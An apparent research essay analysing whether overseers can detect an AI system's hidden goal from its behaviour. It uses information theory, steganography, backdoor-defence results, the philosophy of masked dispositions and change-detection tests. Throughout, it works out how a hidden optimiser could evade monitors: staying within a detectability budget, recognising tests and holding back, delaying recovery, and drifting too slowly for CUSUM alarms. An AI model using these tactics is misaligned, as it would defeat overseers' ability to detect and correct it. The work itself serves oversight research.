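These limits apply to the best possible observer. A small relative entropy therefore guarantees poor detection, but a particular observer may detect nothing even when the relative entropy is large.

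In practice, an overseer of many systems will want few false alarms, which makes the position worse than a sum of 0.9 suggests. If the overseer accepts false alarms 5% of the time, Pinsker's inequality allows a detection rate of up to 15%. But there is a stricter limit. With a false-alarm rate a and a detection rate c, any test must satisfy

a × ln(a/c) + (1 − a) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − c)] ≤ D

At 0.02 nats, this limits the detection rate to about 10.6%. If ten of 1,000 systems have hidden goals, the overseer would on average raise about fifty false alarms and find one of the ten.

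These rates are averages over runs, so they can hide rare behaviour. Suppose a robot behaves exactly like the reference in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the remaining run drives onto the railway tracks, which an ordinary robot never does. The total variation distance is only 0.001, so an observer who watches one run will almost certainly see nothing unusual, although a run in which the robot drives onto the tracks would be conclusive evidence. The relative entropy is about 0.001 nats when averaged over ordinary paths, but infinite when averaged over this robot's own paths, because they include one that is impossible under the reference. Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions, so the smaller value gives the tighter limit on detection.

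### Four grades of camouflage

Camouflage means shaping a path so that it resembles a draw from the reference distribution. How well this works depends on what "resembles" means.

In the strictest sense, an optimiser's paths look ordinary if they have exactly the same distribution as the reference paths. The relative entropy between the two distributions is then zero, and no test on the paths can beat guessing, however much computing power the observer has. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) shows that hidden messages can meet this standard if the distribution of innocent messages satisfies certain conditions. Establishing whether an optimiser's paths can meet it and still achieve something for the optimiser requires a separate theorem.

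Exact camouflage requires exact knowledge of the reference. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, nobody ever has such knowledge for digital media such as photographs, so every practical scheme for hiding messages in them is imperfect. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* suggests that even a reasonable approximation may be unattainable for images and emails. The behaviour of an AI system among people and other software seems at least as hard to model. This is an obstacle for a hidden optimiser, but also for the overseer, who has to model the same behaviour.

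An optimiser might instead accept a small difference and limit its size. Cachin measures the security of a hiding scheme by its relative entropy for this reason. If an optimiser is willing to let the detection rate exceed the false-alarm rate by at most some margin m, Pinsker's inequality tells it that the following detectability budget is safe:

D ≤ 2m²

A margin of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.02 nats, as before. Cutting the margin to 0.01 cuts the budget to 0.0002 nats, and on a single delivery the robot could then favour the station only 51% of the time. The budget scales with the square of the margin, so a margin ten times smaller makes the budget a hundred times smaller, although the robot's bias shrinks only tenfold. The budget covers everything the observer records, rather than each delivery separately.

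A path can also differ greatly from the reference and still be undetectable in practice, because finding the difference would take too much computation. Suppose a program uses a standard cipher and a secret 128-bit key to produce 10,000 random-looking bits. It can produce at most 2^128 different sequences, whereas 10,000 coin flips can produce 2^10,000. If each key gives a different sequence, the relative entropy, averaged over the program's outputs, is 10,000 − 128 = 9,872 bits. An observer with unlimited time could tell the sequence from coin flips almost without error by trying every key, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it. The digits of pi in the previous section went undetected for a similar reason, but only until someone recognised them.

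Hopper and colleagues measure security at this level by the largest advantage any guard can get within fixed limits on computing time and on how much it can ask the sender to transmit. They prove that a sender can hide messages from every efficient guard if one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples from the reference. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Hopper and colleagues argue that the sampling condition is mild because anyone who can communicate innocently can already produce innocent messages.

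The result doesn't carry over directly to optimisation, because an optimiser has to change what happens, while a sender only needs to choose among innocent messages in a way that a partner with the right key can read. Many outcomes are hard to reach using only actions an ordinary system might have taken.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) find a similar gap between what is detectable in principle and in practice. They study backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger. In their game, an attacker starts with a function that answers 0 or 1 to each input. The attacker then receives a randomly drawn trigger and alters the function to change its answer on the trigger while keeping its answers on almost all other inputs. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the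 altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can relearn the function from its answers on a small random sample, predict its answer on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes mistakes rare, provided the altered function differs from the original on few enough inputs. How few depends on the class of functions. But Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for circuits in general, even though the defender has a complete description of the function. An observer of paths would not have that description.

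They also find that defence is easy for decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and the defender can check whether the suspicious input leads to an unusually long chain. Their impossibility proof relies on a deliberate cryptographic construction. They think this is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be hard to decipher in a looser sense. It therefore remains open how often real systems would get this kind of protection without anyone designing it.

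The weakest camouflage only has to pass the monitor in use. The triangle that changed balloons midway had only this kind, since a slightly longer list of agents exposed it. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on the sensors of automated agents. It defines a relative-entropy budget over whole trajectories, but its main experiments adjust that budget to the sensitivity of one detector. Success against that detector is much weaker evidence of concealment than the definition suggests.

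The grades also differ in how long they last. If overseers keep their records, they can re-examine an old path with a better monitor, and a path that only passed the old monitor may then stand out. Camouflage that relies on hard computation lasts until someone finds a faster method or the key. A path within a relative-entropy budget stays equally hard to detect until the overseer gets more records or a better reference.

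### When the system has a task

All of this assumes that the observer has the right reference, and the amount of optimisation measured can depend heavily on that choice. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a robot that tidies a room achieves 11 bits of optimisation if the room would be tidy without it only once in 2,048 cases. If someone else tidied the room half the time, the same tidy room would count for only one bit. One commenter argues that working out what would happen by default is essentially the whole problem.

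Another comment proposes a controlled experiment: set up two identical messy rooms and put the robot in only one of them. This works well for measuring what the whole robot does, but not for finding a hidden goal, because nobody knows how to remove that goal from an AI agent without changing the rest of it.

An agent with an assigned task is supposed to optimise. If roadworks block the canal path, the delivery robot should find another way and still arrive. It therefore recovers from disturbances and makes steady progress, as an optimising system would under Flint's definition. A detector whose reference contains no optimisation, such as a robot moving at random, would flag every working robot. The reference has to be the paths an agent would take if it pursued only the assigned task, and the observer has to look for a second goal.

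This removes much of the evidence that path-based detection relies on. A score for goal-directedness toward the delivery would be high whether or not the robot also wanted to visit the station. The remaining evidence must come from choices the task leaves open, such as which of two equally quick routes to take. A robot that goes past the station 60% of the time makes all its deliveries as fast as an honest robot, and each trip provides only about 0.02 nats of evidence.

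A hidden goal is easier to find when it interferes with the task. If the station route took ten minutes longer, frequent trips that way would make deliveries late. The observer would still have to rule out low effort or poor navigation as the cause. The ability-based score that Everitt and colleagues used had the same weakness. If the two goals require the same actions, the path gives no evidence of the hidden one. A robot that needs access to more streets to deliver parcels would request it whether or not it had another use for that access. Its path has exactly the reference distribution without sacrificing either goal, and will differ only once the goals conflict.

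An unusual choice can also have a legitimate reason that the observer doesn't know about. If the canal path floods after rain, a competent robot will go past the station more often, and an observer who doesn't record the weather may suspect a hidden interest in the station. The better an agent understands its surroundings, the more often it will have reasons its overseers don't know about. A detector that bases its standard of ordinary behaviour on less capable agents would then raise false alarms over skilled choices.

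Overseers can leave less room for a second goal by specifying the task more tightly. If a dispatcher chose the route for each delivery, any departure from it would need an explanation. But the robot could no longer use its own judgement about floods, which may have been the reason for using a capable robot.

### When the reference already contains the hidden goal

Overseers will usually have to estimate the reference from other systems. Even if those systems are honest, the estimate will be imprecise. Suppose ordinary robots make station trips on 50% of deliveries. An estimate from 100 deliveries has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 45% or 55%. The overseer therefore can't yet treat a small preference for the station as abnormal.

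More observations reduce this error, but they don't help if the other systems were also camouflaged. Suppose half of the robots used for the estimate share the hidden interest in the station. The overseer will then estimate an ordinary rate of 55%. A robot that goes past the station 60% of the time differs from this estimate by 5 points instead of 10, and the relative entropy per delivery falls from 0.02 to about 0.005 nats. An honest robot also differs from the estimate by 5 points, in the other direction.

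If all of the reference robots share the interest, the estimated rate is 60%. A new robot with the same interest then matches the reference, while an honest robot looks abnormal. This can happen without the robots coordinating, because the same training process could give them all the same hidden goal. Comparing them with one another would then show only that they are alike.

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows why a defender can't tell from the data alone which behaviour is the honest one. It uses functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on every other. In the actual game, the attacker must choose the original function before the trigger is drawn. If the attacker could wait, they could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and an altered version that answers 1 on some other random input instead. In both cases the defender would receive a function with a single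 1 and an input on which it almost certainly answers 0, and could do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker would have removed an oddity instead of adding one, and the defender would have no independent information about which version came first.

Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects cues that it is in training and doesn't when those cues are missing. The original function stands for a fully cooperative model. They find defences based on learning unsatisfying for this purpose, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. Their relearning defence also requires the altered function to be right almost everywhere, so that random samples rarely include a bad answer. A hidden preference that affects a large share of ordinary choices would make bad answers common in those samples.

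A safer reference would come from a source that is unlikely to share the hidden goal. For the delivery robot, this could be a simple route planner whose rules the overseer can read in full. For a more capable agent, it might be human workers, or a model that a different team trained on different data. But these sources will also differ from the agent in skill and habits, so the observer has to decide which differences matter. Christiano and colleagues place more hope in defences that examine how a model computes its answers, and in giving the defender information about how the model came to be, both of which use evidence from outside the model's path.

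## Hiding recovery from a disturbance

An overseer who cannot trust a reference estimated from other AI systems can instead probe the system, which means deliberately pushing it off course to see whether it returns. The overseer can sometimes predict from physics alone how an uncontrolled system would respond, as with the marble in a bowl. But a probe only shows how the system responds to probes, while the overseer wants to know how it would respond to any disturbance.

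Philosophers call fragility a disposition because it concerns what a glass would do if something struck it. A glass that sits untouched on a shelf for a century is still fragile. Recovery from a disturbance is also a disposition. To call something an optimising system under Flint's definition is to claim that it would return toward its target after a disturbance, whether or not one ever comes.

### Dispositions that don't show

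The philosopher C. B. Martin found counterexamples to the obvious definition of a disposition, the simple conditional analysis, and Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers them decisive. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response on receiving the stimulus. If the analysis were correct, one well-made probe would settle whether a system recovers from a given kind of push.

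Martin's main example is a live wire, meaning one that is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. A device called an electro-fink detects any such touch and immediately makes the wire dead, so every test finds the wire dead even though it was live until the test. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if the stimulus that should trigger it removes it instead. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever something touches it, so a test can create the disposition it was meant to detect.

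*How to Speak of the Colors* (Johnston, 1992) describes cases where an object keeps a disposition but doesn't show it. When a glass cup breaks, a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds break at once. Packing inside the cup can prevent the deformation, so the cup survives a knock even though the glass is as fragile as before. Johnston calls this masking. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) calls the same kind of interference an antidote, after the case of someone who swallows a poison and survives because they have also taken its antidote, which leaves the poison itself unchanged.

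Finks need time to work, which helps an overseer somewhat. Lewis considers the objection that, unless the disposition vanishes instantly, there must be a moment when both the stimulus and the disposition are present, so the response should follow. He replies that many responses build up gradually and can be interrupted partway. A fast circuit breaker is a real electro-fink if the response is defined as enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, but some current still flows before the breaker trips. Similarly, a system that recognises a probe only after the probe has disturbed it may already have begun to correct its course, and the start of a recovery is evidence even if the system doesn't complete it.

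A system that sees the probe coming avoids this leak. Johnston imagines a shy chameleon that is green in the dark, senses when someone is about to look at it, and blushes bright red first. Lewis discusses a similar case, in which an earlier event causes both the stimulus and the loss of the disposition. A defender of the simple analysis can reply that we should imagine the stimulus arriving without the earlier event, and that the response would then follow. This reply is useful to an overseer, because a system that stops correcting for pushes when it sees technicians preparing a test would still correct for the same push if the push came without warning. Overseers might therefore want tests that are hard to recognise.

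### Losing a goal or holding it back

An optimiser that holds still under test may be better described by a fink or by a mask, depending on what changes inside it. Bird imagines an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, his irascibility is finkish, because the drug changes the brain state that underlies it. If he instead stops himself from showing his anger, he remains irascible, so Bird would be inclined to call this an antidote.

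An optimiser that recognises a probe and decides not to respond still has its target and the ability to reach it, and it holds back in order to use them later. In the ordinary case, then, its disposition to recover is better described as masked than as finkish. It would be finkish if the probe removed the optimiser's goal or skill, for example by making it load a different program. Something would then have to restore the goal after the test, or the optimiser would have got rid of itself.

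While an optimiser is masking its recovery, its steering machinery is still present, so someone inspecting the system's internals could find it. In the finkish case the machinery is gone during the test, and the inspector would have to look for whatever brings it back.

However, masking doesn't fit this case perfectly, because Johnston defines it as interference from outside the object, like the packing in the cup, whereas this optimiser interferes with itself. In *Dispositions, rules, and finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who try to follow a rule but have inner tendencies that get in the way. They argue that if those tendencies are relatively permanent, the person is not disposed to follow the rule at all. By the same reasoning, a system that always holds back is not disposed to recover, so it has no recovery to hide.

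That seems right for a system that would hold back after every push for as long as it exists, and an overseer would have little reason to fear its ability to recover. But a system that holds back only when it recognises a test is more accurately described as having two dispositions. It stays put after a probe it recognises and returns after any other disturbance, and the probe shows the overseer only the first of these.

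The chameleon example also shows that "inside" and "outside" depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. Johnston treats the animal's shyness as outside its skin, and counts the skin as green until the shyness changes it. An analyst could likewise treat an AI system's ability to recognise tests as outside the part that steers, but this would not change how the system behaves.

### Can a better definition give a better test?

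Lewis repairs the simple analysis by adding a condition about the disposition's causal basis, which is the property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. In a fragile glass, this is the molecular structure. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the thing received the stimulus and kept the property for long enough.

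Lewis illustrates the need for this with a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass would survive a blow, but only because it would lose its ordinary structure. If it kept that structure, it would break, so it is fragile under his definition.

The definition suggests a test for finks. The overseer prevents the system from changing whatever does the steering, and then disturbs the system. With an AI system, this could mean fixing the weights during the test so that the disturbance could not cause the system to change them.

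The test would not work if the overseer froze the AI system's entire inner state, because a frozen system could not register a push and would never recover, whatever its goals. Lewis makes a similar point about a glass whose entire inner state stays the same during a blow. It could not deform or vibrate, so it would not break. The overseer therefore has to let the system take in information and update its working memory, which may be all the system needs to notice the test and hold back from recovering.

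The repair fails for masks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, because the packed cup keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that the repair works for finks but not for masks, and proposes a further revision. Lewis himself responds by specifying the stimulus more carefully, so that a poison is something that kills when a person ingests it without its antidote.

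Bird objects that nobody can list all the antidotes, and that excluding them in general doesn't work either. Someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, still dies if a cobra then bites them. We can't explain this death by the venom's disposition to kill "in the absence of any antidote to any poison", because an antidote was present, though it doesn't work against venom. Overseers likewise can't list every circumstance in which a system would hold back, and if they counted only tests free of all such circumstances, they would throw out some that worked.

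Lewis also assumes that exact duplicates have the same dispositions if they are under the same laws of nature. The sorcerer's glass must then be as fragile as the others from its production line, so anyone can find out whether it is fragile by striking one of those. An overseer can copy software exactly, and could test a copy away from anything that protects the original. This would reveal a disposition hidden by an outside protector, such as a second program that intervenes during tests, but not one that the software hides by restraining itself, because the copy has the same ability to recognise tests.

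Sometimes a test fails even though nothing is concealed. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* introduces the term "minkish" for dispositions that a thing has but might not display when the relevant stimulus occurs. For example, a system that corrects nine pushes out of ten clearly tends to recover, but a test with a single push would miss this one time in ten.

### A ball, a valley and a robot

*The ground of optimization* compares a ball rolling in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to make sure the ball reaches the bottom. If someone pushes the ball up the slope, gravity brings it back in both cases. The robot can therefore stand idle and still meet its goal. The ball then follows exactly the path it would follow with no robot there, so a detector that watches only the ball's path cannot detect the robot.

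Now someone puts a barrier across the slope. Without the robot, the ball rolls down to the barrier and stops, but a capable robot lifts it over. Replacing the ball with a cube would also work as a probe, because a cube doesn't roll to the bottom but a robot could carry it there. To be informative, a probe has to block the passive route, by which the system would reach the target without steering.

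Suppose the robot knows that someone is testing it. It can hide a recovery in several ways, at different prices.

**No recovery.** The robot leaves the ball at the barrier, where it would be if there were no robot. If the overseer removes the barrier after an hour, gravity moves the ball the rest of the way and the robot has lost only an hour. If the barrier is permanent, the robot has given up its target.

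An optimiser can try to hide its recovery by delaying it. The robot waits until the overseer has gone home and then lifts the ball over the barrier. If the overseer comes back and finds the ball at the bottom with the barrier still in place, something must have moved it. Delay therefore works only if nobody checks later, or if some innocent event could have moved the ball. Flint suggests that the definition of an optimising system could include a time limit, so that a system counts if it tends toward its target up to some time T. An overseer also has to limit how long to watch, and a system can delay its recovery until after that limit.

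A system can hide its recovery by taking a route that the observer isn't watching. The robot might roll the ball around the end of the barrier while the overseer watches the top. This makes the path longer, though perhaps only slightly. The system may also reach a different member of its target set. When someone cuts a branch off a tree, the tree still grows to its full size but in a different shape, so an observer waiting for the old shape to return would wrongly conclude that it hadn't recovered. Similarly, Lewis describes a glass that loses one fragile structure when something strikes it but at once gains another, and so breaks anyway. An observer could detect this by checking whether the glass breaks, but not by checking only for the original mechanism.

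**Passive speed.** With no barrier, the robot might be able to carry the ball down in two seconds, while gravity would take ten. To stay hidden, it lets the ball come down under gravity alone. Powers's test for the controlled variable would not detect any control, because the ball moves exactly as an uncontrolled ball should. The robot still reaches its target, but takes eight seconds longer after every push.

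### What slow recovery costs

A short calculation shows how a small loss of speed adds up when disturbances keep coming. Let x be a variable's distance from its target. At each step the system removes a fraction k of this error, and then a random shock arrives:

new x = (1 − k) × x + shock

The shocks are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². After a long time the variance of x settles at a value V that each further step leaves unchanged:

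V = (1 − k)² V + σ²

V = σ² / [k(2 − k)]

Suppose the passive dynamics close 5% of the error at each step and an optimiser could close 50%. The long-run variance is about 1.33σ² at k = 0.5 and about 10.26σ² at k = 0.05. An optimiser that slows down to the passive rate therefore has about 7.7 times the variance, which makes its typical error about 2.8 times as large.

| Fraction of error closed per step (k) | Steps to halve an error | Long-run variance (in σ²) | Typical error (standard deviation, in σ) |
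| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 10.26 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50.25 | 7.09 |

The same factor applies to a single large push. The sum of the squared errors at each step, starting with the push itself, is the square of the push divided by k(2 − k). Correcting 5% of the remaining error at each step instead of 50% again makes this sum 7.7 times as large.

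In return, the optimiser becomes much harder to detect. Suppose an overseer pushes the variable 10σ away from its target and measures it one step later. On average, a passive system is then at 9.5σ and an optimiser that closes half the error is at 5σ. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between these values misclassifies either system about 1% of the time. An optimiser that closes 5% of the error (k = 0.05) looks exactly like the passive system. With k = 0.06, it gets about 16% less variance than the passive system. The error rates of the best test after one step still sum to 0.96, compared with 1 for guessing.

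An optimiser can also give itself away by recognising a probe late. On these numbers, if it corrects at full strength for one step before it realises the push was a probe, it has already moved the variable to around 5σ.

Overseers might also try smaller pushes, which could produce a correction without setting off concealment. Johnston points out that rhodopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in the retina, is rather like the shy chameleon. It is crimson in the dark and loses its colour when enough light strikes it. We know its original colour because we can view it in light too dim to bleach it. However, reducing the push from 10σ to σ shrinks the gap between the two predictions from 4.5σ to 0.45σ, so the overseer would need about a hundred small pushes to get equally strong evidence.

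How much an optimiser loses by hiding also depends on where the passive dynamics lead. To pass for a satellite without thrusters, an optimiser would have to set k to zero. In the model, the variance then grows by σ² at every step, so the typical error is 10σ after 100 steps and 100σ after 10,000.

Some systems magnify their errors, as colliding billiard balls do. If an error grew by 5% at each step, the typical error after 100 steps would be about 410σ. An optimiser can therefore match the passive speed and stay near its target if the system behaves like a ball in a valley, but it will end up far from the target if the system naturally drifts away. An overseer who can choose which variable to push will learn most by pushing one that would not return on its own.

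### When hiding becomes cheaper

A higher variance matters only if it takes the system out of its target set. Suppose the target is to stay within 2σ of some value. With normally distributed shocks, an optimiser with k = 0.5 would be inside that range about 92% of the time, and one with k = 0.05 only 47% of the time. If the target is to stay within 10σ, the slower optimiser succeeds 99.8% of the time. An optimiser with a wide target range can therefore hide with less loss of performance than one with a narrow range.

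Deadlines have a similar effect. After a push of 10σ, the optimiser with k = 0.5 needs four steps to bring the expected error below σ, while the one with k = 0.05 needs 45. The slower rate is too slow if the deadline is ten steps away, but after 100 steps it leaves only about 0.06σ of the push.

The slower optimiser still suffers from ordinary shocks, unless only its position at the deadline matters. In that case it can recover at the passive rate until the last five steps and then switch to k = 0.5. It finishes with a variance of about 1.34σ², almost the same as if it had corrected strongly all along. The final five steps would look unusual, so this hides the optimiser only if observation ends before them or strong corrections near a deadline are normal.

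Hiding adds the least variance when the optimiser can tell tests from natural disturbances, because it then has to slow down only during tests. If tests take up 1% of the time, the average variance rises by at most about 7%, apart from the error that the tests themselves add. How well AI systems can make this distinction has to be determined empirically.

If an optimiser mistakes a probe for a natural disturbance, it corrects at full strength and may expose itself. An optimiser that can't reliably tell the two apart can avoid this risk by slowing down whenever a test seems possible, but it then also gives up control when nobody is testing it. Slowing down 10% of the time could raise the average variance by as much as 67%, even if only a small part of that time contained real tests.

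## Spreading progress thinly over time

An optimiser that can't tell a test from a natural disturbance could avoid large corrections and approach its target in steps too small to notice. Ordinary behaviour is usually noisy, so a slight bias in each step is hard to see. But an observer can add up the steps and look for the bias in the total.

### Progress under a fixed budget

Suppose a variable changes at random at each step, by an independent amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. A hidden optimiser adds a constant drift d to every change. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the relative entropy between the optimiser's paths and ordinary ones is d²/(2s²) per step. Over n steps it adds up to

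D = n × d² / (2s²)

If the optimiser has to keep D within a fixed detectability budget, the largest drift it can afford is

d = s × √(2D/n)

and its total progress is

n × d = s × √(2Dn)

Progress therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the optimiser needs four times as many steps to get twice as far. The table uses s = 1 and a budget of 0.02 nats, which keeps the sum of any observer's error rates above 0.9.

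| Steps | Drift per step | Total progress | Typical distance by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200 | 1,000 |

Random wandering also grows with the square root of n, so hidden progress is always a fifth of the distance an ordinary path typically covers by chance. This progress is so unreliable that, however long the optimiser takes, it ends up behind its starting point 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a system with no goal.

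The same limit applies to the delivery robot that prefers the station. Over 10,000 deliveries, it can go past the station on at most 50.1% of trips. That is ten more than the expected 5,000, while chance alone typically adds or removes fifty.

The safe drift depends on the length of the whole record. An optimiser that kept the drift of 0.02, which is safe for 100 steps, would gain 200 over 10,000 steps. By then the relative entropy would be 2 nats and the best test's error rates would sum to 0.32. After a million steps, the test would almost never be wrong. To stay hidden, the optimiser therefore needs a drift small enough to be safe over the longest record that anyone will analyse.

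An optimiser is also harder to detect if it spreads the drift evenly, because the evidence from each push grows with the square of the push's size. Gaining 20 over 10,000 steps gives the observer 0.02 nats of evidence. Gaining the same amount in 100 steps gives 2 nats if the observer knows which steps they are, and gaining it in a single step gives 200.

For a steady drift, the likelihood ratio depends only on the total distance covered. The best test therefore compares only the start and end of the path, although in other cases the full path is often more informative than its final state.

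### The same law in radio and steganography

Bash and colleagues proved a similar limit for their hidden radio sender. Over n uses of a noisy channel, the sender can deliver a number of bits proportional to √n to a receiver while the warden does hardly better than guessing. If the message grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect it or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

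*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives an informal derivation. The warden adds up all the power that arrives. The total noise power is proportional to n, but it fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n, and the sender's total extra power has to stay within that fluctuation. The message length is proportional to this extra power, so it can also grow only in proportion to √n. Suppose the warden and the receiver have equally noisy reception, and the sender allows the warden an advantage of at most 0.1 over guessing. The signal can then have about 0.28% of the noise power over 10,000 readings, enough for roughly 20 bits, and about 0.028% over a million readings, enough for roughly 200 bits.

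The warden can enforce this limit with only a power meter and the noise level, without knowing how the sender encodes messages. The sender and receiver keep their shared codebook secret, because a warden who had it could search for particular messages just as the receiver does. An optimiser has no receiver, and the calculation for a steady drift doesn't rely on a secret, because it already assumes that the observer knows the drift's size and direction.

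A similar law holds for hiding messages in files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagines a criminal who hides data in the many pictures on a computer. The authorities' detector is too unreliable to convict anyone on a single picture, so they have to combine its readings. Ker finds that the amount of data the criminal can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of pictures.

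He also finds that the criminal should often not spread the data over all the pictures. If the authorities count how many pictures give a positive reading, the criminal does best to fill a few pictures completely, because a huge positive reading counts no more than a tiny one. If they average the readings, it makes no difference how the criminal splits the data.

For the drifting variable too, spreading progress evenly is the best choice against an observer with the best test, but a cruder test can miss a more blatant change. Suppose an observer counts how many of 10,000 steps go upward. Chance makes this count vary by about 50. A gain of 20 adds about eight upward steps on average if it is spread evenly, but only 0.5 if it comes in a single jump. The jump is therefore harder for this observer to detect, although anyone who looked at the largest step would notice it at once.

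Ker reports that image detectors make so many extreme errors that the variance of those errors may be infinite. The average of the detector's readings then converges more slowly than usual, so the criminal can hide more without being detected. In one such case, the safe amount grows with the two-thirds power of the number of pictures. If the detector counted positive readings instead of averaging, the safe amount would again grow with the square root.

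Ker supported the theory with tens of millions of simulated attacks on one hiding method. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) then measured detectability with four detectors, for messages and cover files of various sizes, and its results closely matched the law.

Bash and colleagues trace both laws to the way relative entropy behaves near zero. If a small change δ in some parameter turns ordinary behaviour into the optimiser's behaviour, then

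D ≈ J × δ² / 2

where J, the Fisher information, measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. For a drift in normal noise, J is 1/s². There is no term proportional to δ because relative entropy is at its minimum when the two distributions are equal. The square-root law therefore doesn't depend on normal noise, and holds for most smooth, small changes.

Spreading progress thinly fails when the optimiser needs an action that an ordinary system never takes, such as driving onto the railway tracks. If the optimiser tolerates a detector advantage of at most 0.1, the chance that it ever takes the action can be at most 10%, however long the record is.

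The law also fails in the other direction if the optimiser can act without changing the distribution. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* explains that perfectly secure schemes can hide an amount proportional to n, though they again need an exact reference. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking square-root results "with a pinch of salt" because whether they hold depends on what the sender can do in a given model.

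### Cumulative sums

So far the drift has lasted for the whole record. If an optimiser instead behaves normally for a long time before it starts to drift, the normal part of the record dilutes the evidence. For example, a drift of 0.1 per step over the last 1,000 of 100,000 steps adds 100 to the total, but chance makes that total vary by about 316. Over the last 1,000 steps alone, chance accounts for only about 32, so the drift stands out, but the observer doesn't know where to start counting. Similarly, Bash and colleagues note that a radio sender can transmit more if the warden doesn't know when the transmission will take place.

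The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, deals with an unknown starting time. The observer keeps a running score, which starts at zero. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives the rule for updating it:

new score = max(0, old score + ln [P(reading | drift) / P(reading | no drift)])

To look for a drift of 1 in normal noise with s = 1, the observer subtracts 0.5 from each reading and adds the result to the score, resetting the score to 0 whenever it falls below 0. If the readings are 0.2, −0.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.3, the scores are 0, 0, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2. The observer raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

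The CUSUM score tends to fall when there is no drift, but it cannot go below zero, so a long period without drift cannot offset later evidence of one. Once a drift begins, the score rises on average by the relative entropy per step, so even a drift too small to see in any one reading pushes the score upward. In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the distribution changes at step 200, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 10 raises the alarm at step 212.

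A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the real one. Let γ be the average time to a false alarm. Among all tests with the same γ, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case. For a fixed drift and a large γ,

average delay ≈ ln γ / (relative entropy per step)

Halving the drift therefore makes the delay about four times as long. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that this formula no longer holds if an adversary knows γ and chooses a smaller drift when γ is larger. The paper derives formulas for the delay in that case. The table gives their results for s = 1 and an average of one million steps between false alarms.

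| Drift per step | Average delay (steps) | Progress before the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 61,000 | 605 |
| 0.003 | 256,000 | 767 |
| 0.001 | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 936,000 | 94 |

With the smallest drift, the alarm comes hardly any sooner than it would for an innocent system, so the alarm is almost worthless as evidence. But the optimiser also gains very little. A drift of about 0.0033 gives the largest gain, about 768 before the alarm. This is more than the 200 that the fixed budget allowed over a million steps, because here the optimiser keeps drifting until an alarm exposes it.

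Ramtin and colleagues prove that this peak grows with the square root of γ. An overseer can therefore cut the optimiser's best total to a tenth by accepting false alarms a hundred times as often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes and how much harm the optimiser can do with its progress.

The table covers the best case for the observer, a test designed for exactly the drift that occurs. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) finds that designing the test for the wrong change increases the delay. The observer could run several tests for different drifts at once, but each would add its own false alarms.

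### Missing nuclear material

Inspectors of nuclear plants have to detect slow losses of material. They divide a plant's records into material balance periods. For each period they add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments and the closing stock, and call the remainder the material unaccounted for. Avenhaus and Jaech explain in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* that safeguards use this figure to signal diversion, the secret removal of material. Measurement errors make the figure differ from zero even when no one has diverted any. In a protracted diversion, someone removes a little at a time and relies on these errors to hide the loss.

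More frequent checks can make detection harder. Suppose each monthly balance has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. They can test each month separately or test the total for the year.

| Diversion | Detected by twelve monthly tests | Detected by one yearly test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kg every month | 47% | 97% |
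| 5 kg in one month | 99% | 42% |

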